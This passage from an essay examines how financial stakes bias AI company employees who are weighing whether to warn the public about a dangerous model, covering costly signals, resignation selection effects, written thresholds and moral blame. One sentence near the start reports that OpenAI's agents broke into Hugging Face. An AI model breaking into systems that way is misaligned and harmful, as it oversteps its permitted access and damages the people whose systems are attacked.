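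Cantrill is right that a vague threat leaves frightened people to imagine the details, and an employee who warns the public should say which parts she has seen herself. But attacks on real computer systems were more than speculation by then, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before. Requiring the most caution from people who raise an alarm also pushes insiders towards silence, as their shares already do. It would be fairer to hold a company's reassurances to the same standard.

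### What giving up money shows

Listeners can judge an employee's sincerity by what she gives up to speak. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that an action can signal a hidden quality if people who have the quality would find the action worthwhile and people who lack it would not. Someone who doesn't believe her own warning will rarely give up $2 million to deliver it, so an employee who gives up that much is probably sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement was a strong signal for this reason, even though he kept his shares in the end.

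A warning is a weaker signal if the employee had little to lose or something else to gain. A researcher who already has a better offer elsewhere gives up less than the headline figure suggests. After the response to Coxon's posts, some people might also consider the attention worth losing a few months of unvested shares.

A sacrifice can at most show that a speaker is sincere. In the earlier example, an insider's warning raised a listener's estimate from 10% to 31%, assuming she was sincere. If the listener thinks she is as likely to be insincere as sincere, and that an insincere warning carries no information, the estimate rises only to about 20%. By giving up her shares, she can raise it to as much as 31%, but no sacrifice can raise it further. To do that, she needs evidence or a record of good judgment.

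When warning the public requires a sacrifice, the employees who do it also tend to be the most alarmed. Suppose 1,000 employees have seen the same evidence of a danger. Their median estimate is a 2% chance of disaster, but ten of them put it above 50%, and those ten are the most likely to resign. Someone might therefore resign publicly even if the danger were small. The people who resign may still be right, and the 990 who remain own shares that give them a financial reason to estimate low. The public would learn much more from an anonymous survey than from counting resignations, especially if staff gave their estimates before discussing them.

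### Steps that protect judgment

Babcock and colleagues found that telling players about the bias did not change their predictions or how often they settled. The players expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

Making people argue against themselves did help. In one experiment, 98 business students bargained in pairs over a legal dispute, and some pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own cases. Only 1 of those 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with 9 of the other 26, and the average gap between the two sides' predictions fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. The students may have guessed what the researchers wanted, and a legal dispute is simpler than a judgment about AI. But the exercise takes only half an hour, so an employee inclined to keep quiet should write the best case that the model is dangerous and that a warning would work,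 and one who is about to resign should write the best case that she is mistaken.

She can also decide in advance what would make her speak out. She might write down that if the model still helps testers plan an attack in more than 5 of 100 attempts, and managers approve its release anyway, she will report this to the state attorney general within a week. It is best to do this before she sees the results, when she doesn't yet know which threshold would suit her. She should leave out confidential details, because a private file of test data could give the company grounds to dismiss her.

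An employee can keep changing her thresholds, though. Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI described the risk levels in its first safety framework as speculative and open to refinement, and she can likewise refine her own thresholds each time the model reaches them. She can make that harder by giving a dated copy to someone else and explaining any change to that person in writing. Written thresholds also can't cover a danger nobody foresaw, so she may need to act even when none has been reached.

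An employee deciding whether to warn the public should test her reasoning on someone with no stake in the answer. Most colleagues own the same shares, and a campaigner against AI may hope that she resigns. A lawyer can keep her secrets, but one who would earn a share of a whistleblower award also has something to gain, so she is better off paying by the hour. An outsider may not be able to judge the test results, but he can notice when her reasons keep changing while her conclusion stays the same. She could first describe the problem as if it were at a drug company, so that he judges the argument before he knows whose money depends on it.

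Selling shares removes only part of the stake. If the veteran's company had Anthropic's terms and he sold as much as they allow by early 2027, $5.75 million of his wealth would still depend on the company. He can sell the rest of his vested shares through a trading plan, but he should set it up before he sees any alarming result. He can't sell his unvested shares.

Pledging shares to charity only partly protects an employee's judgment. An early Anthropic employee who pledges $1 million of shares has less to gain for himself. But the company adds three shares for each one he pledges, so the charities stand to receive $4 million. A warning that halved the share price would cost them $2 million, and he can tell himself that he is keeping quiet for the sake of the poor. He may find this bias harder to notice than a selfish one because the motive is honourable.

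Savings probably help more. If the newcomer had $300,000 instead of $100,000, losing her $2 million grant would measure 2.04 instead of 3.04 on the log-wealth scale. A couple who take on a mortgage they can only pay with unvested shares do the opposite, so every worrying test result threatens their home. Saving takes time and does nothing for the visa holder's right to stay, but it makes the bad conclusion less frightening to reach.

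### Whether a convenient belief excuses silence

In an 1877 essay, the philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He has doubts about its safety, but he puts them aside by telling himself that it has survived many voyages, and he comes to believe sincerely that it is seaworthy. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to believe what he did on the evidence he had. He added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

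An AI employee who talks herself out of a warning may resemble the shipowner, but many such employees are less at fault. The shipowner stifled his doubts, while she may never have had any because a colleague's memo reassured her first. Philosophers such as Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that someone who acts wrongly out of ignorance deserves blame only if the ignorance traces back to a time when she knowingly neglected something she ought to have done. On their view, an engineer who has never suspected that her shares affect her judgment is blameless. That would excuse many employees, since biased people tend to think they are immune to bias.

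It would not excuse someone who knows about the bias and does nothing to guard against it. Spiekermann argues that people have obligations of inquiry, which require them to find out morally relevant facts when they have a reasonable opportunity. The same reasoning supports a duty to protect one's judgment before it is needed. Writing down a threshold and asking an adviser take a few hours and put nobody's visa at risk. The sacrifice involved may excuse the visa holder from warning the public, but it doesn't excuse him from these steps.

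A person with $8 million in one company's shares has more reason to doubt his own judgment than a contractor who owns none. If the veteran judged a dangerous chatbot safe without taking any precautions against bias, his silence was wrong, and his sincerity excuses him only a little. If he listed the arguments against his view, consulted someone without a stake and still got it wrong, he made a mistake that a careful person could make. He shouldn't correct for the bias by assuming the worst, since that would also be an unexamined belief.

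An excuse based on ignorance also stops working once the person learns the truth. If a colleague shows the newcomer the transcripts she had avoided, and they are as bad as the test suggested, she can no longer use her belief in the memo as an excuse.
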